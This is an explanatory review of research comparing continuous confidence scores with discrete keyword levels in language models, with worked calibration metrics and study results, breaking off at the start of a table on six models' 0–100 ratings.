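# Continuous confidence scores and discrete keyword levels in language models

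## What confidence scores and rating levels are, and how they are judged

Large language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so people who build on these models often want an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. The model can give this estimate as a number on a fine scale or as one of a few levels named by words. The format affects how accurate the estimate is and how people can safely use it.

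Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, put trivia questions to a range of models. One question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The right answer is Cleisthenes, and a model that gives it could report its confidence in any of these formats:

- a number from 0 to 100, such as 95
- a phrase from a fixed list, such as "almost certain"
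- a phrase with a stated range, such as "almost certain" (0.9–1.0)

In their main experiments, Yoon and colleagues used a prompt that lists ten confidence classes with stated ranges, each a tenth wide, from "almost no chance" (0.0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The model returns only the name of the class, so the output looks the same as it would if the prompt listed the phrases without ranges. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) contains a very similar prompt, in which the model rates an answer it gave earlier. Some class names differ between the two prompts. For example, the range from 0.1 to 0.2 is "really unlikely" in the 2026 paper and "highly unlikely" in the list that Yoon and colleagues used. Ordinary English doesn't determine which name is right, so the meaning has to come from the stated range.

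A continuous score is a number requested on a fine scale, such as 0–1 or 0–100, even if the model uses only a few of the available values. A keyword level is one entry in a short, fixed list of words or phrases, which may or may not have numeric ranges attached.

### Stated confidence, token probability and agreement

All of these formats produce verbalized confidence, which is an estimate in the model's output text of how likely its answer is to be correct. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced the idea as "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to attach either a number such as "61%" or a phrase such as "medium confidence" to its answers to arithmetic problems.

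Token probability is a different signal. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some interfaces let a developer read these values. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of a whole answer y to a question x as a product over its T tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

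The probability of a longer answer is a product of more factors, so it tends to be lower. Researchers therefore often take the T-th root before comparing answers. Multiple-choice questions are simpler. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to sum to one.

This measures uncertainty about wording, which can differ greatly from uncertainty about the claim. Lin and colleagues point out that if a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the claim itself is in no doubt. A false sentence can also have a high probability. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally.

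An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the token probability of that answer after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change alone reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated.

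A developer who can't read token probabilities can estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. Xiong and colleagues define agreement as the share of sampled answers that match the original one, so seven matches out of ten give 0.7. However, a model can repeat its mistakes. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) drew three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions from two models. One model got nine questions wrong, and for four of those, all three extra answers matched the wrong one. The other model got eight wrong, and the same thing happened for two of them.

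A result about one signal doesn't carry over to another. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found token probability the best calibrated of their signals and stated percentages the worst. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had found stated confidence typically better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, which they had to estimate by repeated sampling. One signal can also be used to train another. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, asked a model whether its own answer was true and read the probability of the token "true". They converted that probability into a phrase such as "highly unlikely" and trained the model to produce the phrase. Verbalized confidence remains popular mainly because it works with any model that outputs text and doesn't need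 repeated samples.

### Confidence and strength

A strength rating measures how strong a causal link is, which is separate from how certain it is. Suppose an article states that a new tax slightly reduced smoking. A model may be almost certain that the article describes a causal link and still rate the link as weak. If the article had said that the tax might halve smoking, the strength would be high and the certainty low. "Slightly" and "might" are cue words, which are words in a source text that signal strength or certainty. A single number between 0 and 1 can't record both strength and certainty.

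The distinction matters in work on fuzzy cognitive maps, which are diagrams of causes and effects. Every arrow has a weight, positive if cause and effect move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions. In *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025), a model checks each pair of concepts in a text for evidence of influence and sets the weight from the language used. It can also quote the passage that supports the arrow. In *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026), the model first checks for causal links and discards concepts without one, then scores the intensity of each link from the "linguistic strength" of the wording.

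Confidence and strength also need different tests. If a model gives many answers a confidence of 0.7, anyone with the answer key can check whether seven in ten are right. An arrow weight of 0.7 can't be checked this way, because it isn't a prediction of how often answers are right. A researcher can instead compare it with human ratings, or check that stronger wording gets a higher number. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) uses the second method. It has a model turn words such as "slightly", "somewhat" and "considerably" into numeric allocations, and tests how far the order of the numbers follows the intensity of the words. So even good evidence that keyword levels improve the calibration of confidence would not be enough to justify using them in strength ratings.

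### What changes between a number and a keyword

Asking a model to choose one of ten phrases instead of giving a number from 0 to 100 reduces granularity, the number of distinct values a scale allows, from 101 to 10. It also replaces numerals with words. If the prompt states a range for each phrase, every level is defined, whereas a typical number scale defines only its two ends. The number scales below follow the prompt in *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which labels the bottom of the scale "no confidence" and the top "absolute certainty".

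| What the prompt offers | Values allowed | Named by words | Defined in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 | 101 | Ends only | Ends only |
| A number from 0 to 20 | 21 | Ends only | Ends only |
| Ten phrases | 10 | All | None |
| Ten phrases with ranges | 10 | All | All |
| Ten numbered levels with ranges | 10 | None | All |

An experiment that compares a 0–100 scale with ten phrases with ranges changes the granularity, the wording and the definitions all at once, so it can't show which change mattered. Dai and Wang isolate granularity by varying the number of values while keeping the wording of the ends constant. Yoon and colleagues isolate the definitions by running their phrases both with and without ranges. The effect of the words themselves is harder to isolate. Lin and colleagues came fairly close by training GPT-3 to use five levels, each covering a fifth of the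 probability range. Meaningless names for the levels worked slightly better than names such as "lowest", "low" and "medium". But that model learned its levels from about 10,000 training examples, and the result may not hold for a current model that is given a list of phrases for the first time in a prompt.

The number of values on a scale sets only an upper limit on how much information the scale conveys. Dai and Wang found that models given 101 values mostly return a few round numbers.

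The case for keyword levels often merges two arguments, one about what suits readers and one about calibration. Yoon and colleagues write that continuous probabilities are "less desirable" for estimating a model's confidence, and cite Chaudhry and colleagues in support. But Chaudhry and colleagues argue for phrases largely because they suit readers. They hold that people find "highly unlikely" more intuitive than 10%, that phrases fit more naturally into a sentence, that language can indicate where the doubt comes from, and that phrases suit text-to-speech. All of this could be true of a model whose phrases were badly calibrated. Yoon and colleagues do provide evidence about calibration, which generally got worse when their models gave a bare probability. Tian and colleagues, however, concluded that models express uncertainty at least as well with numbers as with words.

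The claim has three versions that an experiment could test. The first is that levels are better calibrated, meaning the stated confidence is closer to the share of answers that are correct. The second is that levels discriminate better, meaning they better separate correct answers from wrong ones. The third is that levels are safer weights when a program feeds the scores into a threshold, a vote or a weighted sum.

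Any of these could hold without the others. The version about weights depends on stability as well as accuracy. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask again for confidence in the same fixed answers, the scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, enough to change 4% to 9% of decisions at a threshold of 0.8. Rounding the scores to levels a tenth wide would remove less of this movement than expected. If scores lay evenly along the scale, a shift of 0.08 would cross a boundary four times in five, and each crossing would change the weight by a full 0.1. Levels that the model chooses directly may be steadier than rounded scores, but this would need to be measured.

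### The metrics, worked through on ten answers

Every metric here needs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer and a verdict of right or wrong. Verbal phrases must first be converted to numbers. If the prompt states a range for each phrase, the usual choice is the midpoint, so "almost certain" (0.9–1.0) becomes 0.95 and "likely" (0.6–0.7) becomes 0.65. If it doesn't, the numbers must come from another source. Tian and colleagues tried both a survey of 123 people and the measured accuracy of answers given with each phrase on a separate set of questions. Because people read the same phrase differently, Terranova and colleagues object to using single numbers and instead assign each phrase a probability distribution. A correct answer may be worded differently from the reference answer, so Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judge whether the two were equivalent.

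Suppose a model gives ten answers, and eight are correct. In one run, it rates all ten answers 95. In another, it rates the same answers with phrases, calling six "almost certain" and four "likely". All six "almost certain" answers are correct, and so are two of the "likely" ones. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not evidence for either format.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe the ideal as a model for which a share q of the answers given with confidence q is correct. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so a single answer can't be well or badly calibrated. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 95% and 80% of them are correct, it is overconfident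 by 15 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one figure. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

The scores of 95 all fall in one bin, so their ECE is |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15. The phrases fall in two bins and have a lower, and therefore better, ECE of 0.6 × |1.00 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.65| = 0.09.

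A well-known flaw of ECE is that it can be zero even when the ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model had rated every answer 80, its ECE would be zero, but the ratings would not help find the two errors. Tian and colleagues make the same point about a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and reports 50% each time. Dai and Wang warn that the estimate also becomes unreliable when a model uses only two or three values, because most bins are then sparse or empty. In Kim and Kang's comparison, however, changing how calibration error was estimated moved the gap between stated and token confidence by only 0.005 to 0.027, much less than changing the prompt did.

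The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. In the run of 95s, each correct answer adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, which averages to 0.1825. The phrases average 0.1105. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the score reaches its minimum only when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. Lin and colleagues describe it as combining calibration with "sharpness". Of the 0.1825, miscalibration accounts for 0.0225, the square of the 0.15 gap. The other 0.16 would remain even if the model had said 80 every time, because a constant score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For the phrases, miscalibration accounts for 0.0105 and the other 0.10 would remain without it.

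Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, whatever their absolute values. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Eight correct and two wrong answers make 16 pairs. If every answer has a score of 95, all 16 pairs tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. With the phrases, the six "almost certain" answers rank above both wrong ones in 12 pairs. The two correct "likely" answers tie with the two wrong ones in the other four pairs, which count as two. The AUROC is (12 + 2)/16 = 0.875.

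| Ratings of the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.5 |
| All at 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| "Almost certain" as 0.95, "likely" as 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.1105 | 0.875 |
| "Almost certain" as 1.0, "likely" as 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.875 |

The last row keeps the same phrases but replaces each phrase's midpoint with its accuracy on these ten answers. ECE and the Brier score improve even though the model's output is the same, and AUROC doesn't change because the order of the answers doesn't. When researchers compare words and numbers by ECE, the result therefore depends partly on the table they use to convert the words to numbers.

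In this example the phrases score better than the run of 95s on every metric because they express two levels of confidence instead of one. A model that used the numbers 95 for the same six answers and 65 for the other four would get identical figures.

A still finer scale could break the ties among the four "likely" answers. AUROC would rise to 1 if the scale placed both correct answers above both wrong ones, and fall to 0.75 if it placed them below. Extra values help only if the differences between them carry information about which answers are correct, and much of the disagreement over continuous scores is about whether they do. Even a high AUROC needs careful interpretation. Yoon and colleagues found overconfident models that gave 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the multiple-choice options and 85% when they had to choose the nearest option, and those two values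 were enough to inflate the AUROC.

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports covered dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration figure. The evidence on confidence expressed in numbers and words comes instead from academic experiments, many on fairly small open models.

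## Experiments that compare numbers, words and labelled ranges

The most direct comparison of the three formats is a side experiment by Yoon and colleagues, who mainly studied whether reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models. With the ten labelled ranges, the reasoning models did better in 33 of 36 comparisons, with a lower ECE, a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC than their non-reasoning counterparts. To check that this didn't depend on the format, Yoon and colleagues repeated the trivia part of the study twice, once with the ten phrases alone and once with a bare probability such as 0.95.

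### One set of questions in three formats

The questions came from the TriviaQA and NonambigQA datasets, with 1,000 from each. The models got roughly three-quarters of the TriviaQA questions right, but only about half of the NonambigQA questions. All were open models with about 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, GLM and EXAONE families. Each model reasoned to an answer, assessed its confidence in writing, and then reported that confidence in the required format.

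Yoon and colleagues report these results separately for each model. The table below averages them over seven of the eight models tested in all three formats. It omits Qwen3 in thinking mode because its published row for labelled ranges is identical to that of another model, QwQ, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Including Qwen3 would not change how bare numbers compare with the other two formats.

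| Format | TriviaQA: ECE | Brier | AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten phrases with ranges | 0.104 | 0.168 | 0.738 | 0.277 | 0.294 | 0.696 |
| Ten phrases alone | 0.101 | 0.161 | 0.749 | 0.259 | 0.281 | 0.704 |
| Bare probability | 0.157 | 0.190 | 0.775 | 0.335 | 0.354 | 0.719 |

On both datasets, bare probabilities had the worst calibration and the best discrimination. Compared with labelled ranges, they had a higher ECE in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset and a higher Brier score in all 14, but also a higher AUROC in 10. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-Instruct and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct, which had a lower AUROC with bare probabilities on both datasets. Yoon and colleagues comment on the worse calibration but don't discuss the higher AUROC.

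The stated ranges made surprisingly little difference. On average, the phrases did slightly better without them on every metric, but the effect differed between the two kinds of model. All four non-reasoning models had a lower ECE with the phrases alone on both datasets, while the three reasoning models had a lower ECE with the ranges in five of six cases. Reasoning models may have more opportunity to work out where their confidence falls among the ranges, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

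Some of these differences could be due to chance. When Yoon and colleagues drew five new samples of 1,000 questions for two of the models, AUROC varied with a standard deviation of about 0.01 to 0.02. A gain of 0.023, the average on NonambigQA, would be weak evidence from a single model. It is stronger evidence as an average over seven models, although several share a base model and so aren't independent tests. Each format also needed a fresh run, in which a model could give different answers, so the confidence ratings in the three formats don't apply to exactly the same answers.

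The trade-off between calibration and ranking is much larger in the reasoning models:

| Models and dataset | ECE, ranges | ECE, number | AUROC, ranges | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models, TriviaQA | 0.058 | 0.132 | 0.774 | 0.826 |
| Four non-reasoning models, TriviaQA | 0.138 | 0.175 | 0.711 | 0.736 |
| Three reasoning models, NonambigQA | 0.231 | 0.339 | 0.738 | 0.783 |
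| Four non-reasoning models, NonambigQA | 0.312 | 0.332 | 0.664 | 0.670 |

On NonambigQA, the reasoning models were clearly better calibrated than the others when they used labelled ranges. With bare numbers, that advantage disappeared, but their lead in AUROC grew. Someone who tested only bare numbers and measured only ECE could therefore conclude that reasoning doesn't improve a model's confidence estimates on these questions. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the reasoning models' larger trade-off between calibration and AUROC is more relevant to them, although they are also far bigger than the models tested.

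### Why calibration and ranking can move in opposite directions

ECE depends on the values of the scores, and AUROC depends only on their order. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. When the prompt offers labelled ranges, the model rates every answer a "very good chance" (0.7–0.8), which counts as 0.75. The ECE is 0.15, and the AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores tie.

When the prompt asks for a number, the model gives 0.99 to the six correct answers and to one of the wrong ones, and 0.90 to the other three wrong answers. All ten scores fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.963 and the accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE rises to 0.363. However, if each correct answer is paired with each wrong one, the correct answer has the higher score in 18 of the 24 pairs and ties in the other six, for an AUROC of 0.875. The Brier score is 0.26 for the phrases and 0.34 for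 the numbers. These figures are invented, but they show the same pattern as the averages above.

The better format therefore depends on the use. A developer who sends the least certain answers to a human reviewer only needs to rank the answers, so it doesn't matter that every number is too high. But a reader who takes 0.99 to mean a 1% chance of error would be badly misled. A developer with enough checked answers can also correct scores that are consistently too high, but no correction can separate answers with the same score.

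Part of the gap in ECE may come from the scoring. A phrase is scored as the midpoint of its range, so the highest possible score is 0.95, while a bare number can be 1. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and always reports the highest confidence has an ECE of 0.25 with phrases and 0.30 with numbers. Because each range is 0.1 wide, replacing a number with the midpoint of its range changes it by at most 0.05. The average difference in ECE between the formats was close to that, at 0.053 on TriviaQA and 0.058 on NonambigQA. The scoring can't explain the whole gap, because ECE changed by much more for some models. For R1-Distill-Qwen, a Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 with ranges to 0.184 with a number.

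Calibration can also get worse while ranking improves when the format stays the same. In another experiment, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove expressions such as "I think" and "maybe" from the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen, then had R1-Distill-Qwen report its confidence again with the labelled ranges. On TriviaQA, its ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.109, but its AUROC also rose, from 0.782 to 0.837. The model had become overconfident and reported almost nothing except 95% and 65%. Answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% generally wrong, so these two values ranked the answers better than the wider spread had. The higher AUROC of bare numbers therefore doesn't show that the models made use of a finer scale.

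A change in procedure can have a similar effect. Yoon and colleagues also had the non-reasoning models propose four candidate answers, each with a confidence level, and kept the answer with the highest confidence. On TriviaQA, this raised ECE and AUROC for three of the four models. For GLM-4, ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.139 and AUROC from 0.675 to 0.737, a larger shift than most models showed when the format changed.

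Better reasoning can improve both calibration and discrimination. Yoon and colleagues gave GLM-4 three examples of a reasoning model's exploratory thinking to imitate. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell to 0.029, from 0.150 with a two-step prompt that had no examples, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. No change of format in the study improved both metrics as much.

### Freely chosen hedges in seven languages

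Terranova and colleagues compared numbers with words in a broader test that used a different kind of wording. They tested 23 variants of open models from five families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. One prompt asked for confidence as a percentage. Another asked for a hedge, meaning any phrase that expresses a degree of certainty, and let the model choose the phrase.

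Hedges were better calibrated than percentages, which came last of all the signals tested. This result agrees with the averages from Yoon and colleagues and covers far more models and languages. But it doesn't specifically support using a fixed list of levels, because these models had no list.

Terranova and colleagues based the hedges' numerical values on how readers interpreted them. GPT-5 mini wrote answers at four levels of certainty, and the researchers selected 80 per language. Native speakers then read each answer and set two sliders to the lowest and highest chance of being correct that the AI seemed to assign to it. The researchers used these intervals to fit a probability distribution for each expression. To score a new hedge, a program found the most similar expressions in the collection and combined their distributions. Its estimate of the average reading was off by 0.075 on average.

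The intervals show how imprecise hedges are. Across the four levels, the average English interval ran from 0.39 to 0.61, a width of 0.23. Italian readers gave the narrowest intervals, averaging 0.22, and Hindi readers the widest, averaging 0.29. Even the Italian average is more than twice the width of one of the ten labelled ranges Yoon and colleagues used. Readers therefore usually can't place a hedge within a tenth of the scale when no range is stated.

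Speakers of different languages also assigned different probabilities to the hedges. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain expressions higher probabilities than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave the most certain ones lower probabilities. The differences were largest at the ends of the scale and smallest in the middle.

For about 11% of the expressions, readers of the same language gave intervals that fell into separate groups with no overlap. In Japanese the share was 25%. Most of the English cases were due to one unusual reader, but three answers, including "I guess d", split the readers more evenly. The true disagreement may be greater than these figures, because Terranova and colleagues excluded six of their 70 readers for failing attention checks. A reader failed by placing a high-certainty expression too low or a low-certainty one too high, so the checks removed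 careless readers but could also have removed people who sincerely understand the words differently.

This scoring method complicates the comparison with percentages. When a model writes "100%", its score is 1. When it writes "I'm sure it's b", its score depends on how sure people think that sounds, and they may well put it below 1. If the model is overconfident, the lower score is closer to its accuracy. Some of the advantage of hedges could therefore come from the readers rather than the model. The method is right for measuring what users will believe, but it is less useful for testing whether words help a model judge its own answers.

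After allowing for differences in accuracy, Terranova and colleagues found that language strongly affected how well calibrated hedges were. The calibration of hedges differed significantly in 42 of 84 comparisons between pairs of languages, while that of percentages differed significantly in 10 of 84. The percentages varied more from model to model, which makes real differences harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that their calibration carries over better between languages. But someone who has tested a set of hedges in English can't assume the same calibration in Japanese.

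### Two ratings of the same answer

In the experiments described above, changing the confidence format could also change the answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, avoided this problem by having the model answer a multiple-choice question first. In a later call, the model saw the question and its answer and rated its confidence, either with ten labelled ranges or as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompts ruled out reasoning or explanation.

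The four models, all run in non-reasoning mode, were Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 (open models from Google), GPT-4o and Qwen 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Kumaran converted to multiple choice with four options, and MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options.

| Dataset and model | ECE, ranges | ECE, number | AUROC, ranges | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 | 0.246 | 0.276 | 0.560 | 0.555 |
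| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 | 0.351 | 0.421 | 0.533 | 0.507 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.587 | 0.606 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 | 0.268 | 0.176 | 0.557 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 | 0.087 | 0.318 | 0.597 | 0.507 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 | 0.316 | 0.418 | 0.637 | 0.502 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.408 | 0.504 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 | 0.311 | 0.347 | 0.645 | 0.675 |

Labelled ranges were again better calibrated, in six of the eight rows, but here they also ranked the answers better in five. The same format did better on both metrics in seven rows, and only Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro showed the trade-off that appears in the averages from Yoon and colleagues.

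The MMLU-Pro rows for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 deserve little weight. Gemma 3 gave a usable number for only 307 of 500 questions. Gemma 4 gave one for 296, and 292 of those were 100, so its numbers could hardly rank its answers by confidence. Without these two rows, labelled ranges do better in four of six comparisons on ECE and three of six on AUROC.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Yoon and colleagues' study, bare numbers also improved ranking only slightly for non-reasoning models, by 0.025 on TriviaQA and 0.006 on NonambigQA. Most of the gain came from reasoning models, and Kumaran didn't collect numerical ratings from those. The evidence that numbers rank answers better therefore comes mainly from three reasoning models and two trivia datasets.

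Kumaran's design also shows that the two formats agree only weakly about individual answers. The rank correlations between class and number were 0.36 to 0.51 on SimpleQA. On MMLU-Pro they were 0.39 for GPT-4o, 0.46 for Qwen 3, and close to zero for the two Gemma models, whose numbers were incomplete. Tied scores inevitably lower the correlations somewhat, but values this low suggest that changing the format changes which answers a model rates as doubtful, as well as how finely it reports the doubt.

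### Confidence and the decision to keep an answer

A larger problem in Kumaran's study was that neither format separated right answers from wrong ones well. The highest AUROC for either format was 0.675. The probability that the same models assigned to their chosen option when they answered had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and it beat both formats in every row of the table.

In a final step, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to withhold it and say "I don't know". Kumaran found that the model's earlier stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The AUROC for the choice was higher by a median of 0.13 with labelled ranges and 0.20 with numbers. For the option probabilities, the median difference was only 0.018. In four reasoning models that used labelled ranges on four datasets, the AUROC for the choice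 was higher in 15 of 16 cases, with a median difference of 0.16.

This result would be unremarkable if stated confidence were a rough estimate of correctness and the model withheld any answer whose estimate fell below some cut-off. The estimate would then predict very well whether the model answers, but would predict correctness only as well as its accuracy allowed.

To test this, Kumaran used the option probability as a proxy for the evidence behind an answer, and used linear regression to remove the part of the stated confidence that this probability could predict. In the non-reasoning models, what remained of the labelled ratings predicted correctness no better than chance (average AUROC 0.473), but it did help predict the decision to withhold an answer (0.664). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, separately from any estimate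 of whether the answer is right.

The test doesn't fully rule out the simpler explanation, because an error in the estimate that affects both the rating and the later choice would still predict the choice after the regression. But under either explanation, part of what the model reports is unrelated to correctness.

Evidence from inside the models fits Kumaran's view better. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier used the model's activations just after the answer, before any mention of withholding, to predict whether the model would later withhold that answer. Its AUROC was 0.94, compared with only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. Kumaran then took a direction in the activations linked to stated confidence and removed what it shared with option probability. Shifting the activations along this direction towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers.

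Labelled ranges may keep a model from reporting 100 for nearly everything, as Gemma 4 did, but if Kumaran is right, no change of format can add information about correctness that the report lacks. The finding also matters for how developers test confidence scores, because a score that predicts when a model will decline to answer may look reliable in use and still miss many of the errors.

### Seven prompts for one answer

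Each of these studies compares one or two prompts per format, so a difference between formats could be a difference between particular prompts. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much the prompt matters by asking for confidence in seven ways:

- as a probability from 0 to 1, from 0% to 100%, or from 0 to 10
- with the word "confidence" or "certainty" in place of "probability"
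- as one of 13 phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain"
- as one of the same 13 phrases, listed as lettered options

Xia and colleagues measure robustness as 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence scores that different prompts produce for equivalent answers, averaged over questions. A score of 1 means the prompt makes no difference. Over four question-answering datasets, rewording the request for confidence gave a robustness of 0.913, or an average standard deviation of 0.087. When they reworded only the instruction to answer the question, the standard deviation was 0.014.

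A standard deviation of 0.087 is larger than the average difference in ECE between bare numbers and labelled ranges in the study by Yoon and colleagues. The two quantities aren't directly comparable, because shifts in individual scores can cancel out in an average. But a deviation that large still makes a comparison with one prompt per format weak evidence about the formats in general.

The disagreement was greatest between numbers and words. Scores from the different number scales and nouns correlated more closely with each other than with scores from the phrases. Larger models were more consistent across prompts than models with up to 32 billion parameters, the size that Yoon and colleagues used.

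Some of this disagreement arises because the papers use different tables to turn phrases into numbers. Xia and colleagues took their values from a survey of how people understand probability words. Their table puts "unlikely" at 0.20 and "chances are slight" at 0.10. In the prompt that Yoon and colleagues used, the midpoints for the same phrases are 0.35 and 0.25. "Almost certain" is 0.95 in both. The choice of table therefore matters most for low confidence. Models seldom report low confidence on these datasets, so the choice would matter more on questions where they often expressed doubt. A later section covers whether a model uses a phrase consistently.

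These results measure consistency between prompts and don't show which prompt is best calibrated, so they neither confirm nor contradict the advantage of labelled ranges. They also don't include phrases with stated ranges, which might agree better with the numbers because both would refer to the same scale.

Xia and colleagues also tested whether confidence changes with the answer. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much more the scores differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, the result was between 0.03 and 0.08 on the four datasets. A model that gave two incompatible answers to a question usually reported nearly the same confidence in both.

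ECE and AUROC can look good even when scores don't distinguish between answers to the same question. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer a score equal to the chance that a random answer to that question would be correct. The scores didn't depend on which answer was given, yet they had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, because answers to easy questions are more often right. A high AUROC in any of the experiments above could therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognise hard questions. That ability is useful for deciding which questions to send to a person, but it doesn't help a program choose between two candidate answers to the same question.

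It isn't enough either for confidence to change a lot with the answer, because it can change in the wrong direction. In one example from the paper, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It gave its wrong answer, "convex", a confidence of 1 and its correct answer, "concave", a confidence of 0.

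## Why a 0–100 scale yields only a few round numbers

When asked for confidence from 0 to 100, models mostly answer with a few round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. Whether a fine scale can help depends partly on why they rarely use the other values.

### How a model writes a number

A language model writes "87" the same way it writes a word. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to those probabilities, then adds it to the text. The process repeats for the next token. *DEL* (2026), a paper on training models to handle numbers, describes this token-by-token method as typical.

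Depending on the model, 87 may be one token or two. Gemma 3 writes 95 as a 9 followed by a 5, according to Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a study of how models arrive at their confidence scores. For a model that works digit by digit, the probability of writing 87 is

p(87) = p(8) × p(7 | 8)

where the second factor is the probability of a 7 once the 8 is in place. The model therefore commits to the eighties before it chooses between 87 and 88. Tokens also don't show which numbers are close together. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) gives the example of $799, which becomes the tokens 79 and 9 and has no token in common with $800.

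Training doesn't directly teach the model which numbers are close to each other either. It raises the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in a text, usually by minimizing cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the next digit is 8 and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, whether the model puts the other 0.9 on 7 or on 2, although 7 is a much better guess. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues point out in *Regress, Don't Guess* (2024) that this loss treats numbers as categories with no order.

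A model can still learn the order from its data. Song and Bahri (2025) found in *Decoding-Based Regression* that models trained with the ordinary loss to predict numerical quantities did as well as standard regression methods and could also represent smooth distributions. But those models had numerical targets to learn from. Confidence scores have no comparable targets to make 87 and 88 mean different things, and the difference would be hard to learn. If answers rated 87 and 88 were right 87% and 88% of the time, respectively, it would take about 8,700 answers at each score for the gap to reach two standard errors.

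### Six models on the standard scale

Dai and Wang measured how many confidence values models use. Their paper, *Beyond 0–100*, was titled *Rescaling Confidence* in an earlier version. They gave six models 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Each model answered and then rated its confidence as a whole number. The software always picked the most probable token.

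| Model | Most common value | Share of reports | Share of top three values | Distinct values used | Accuracy at most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
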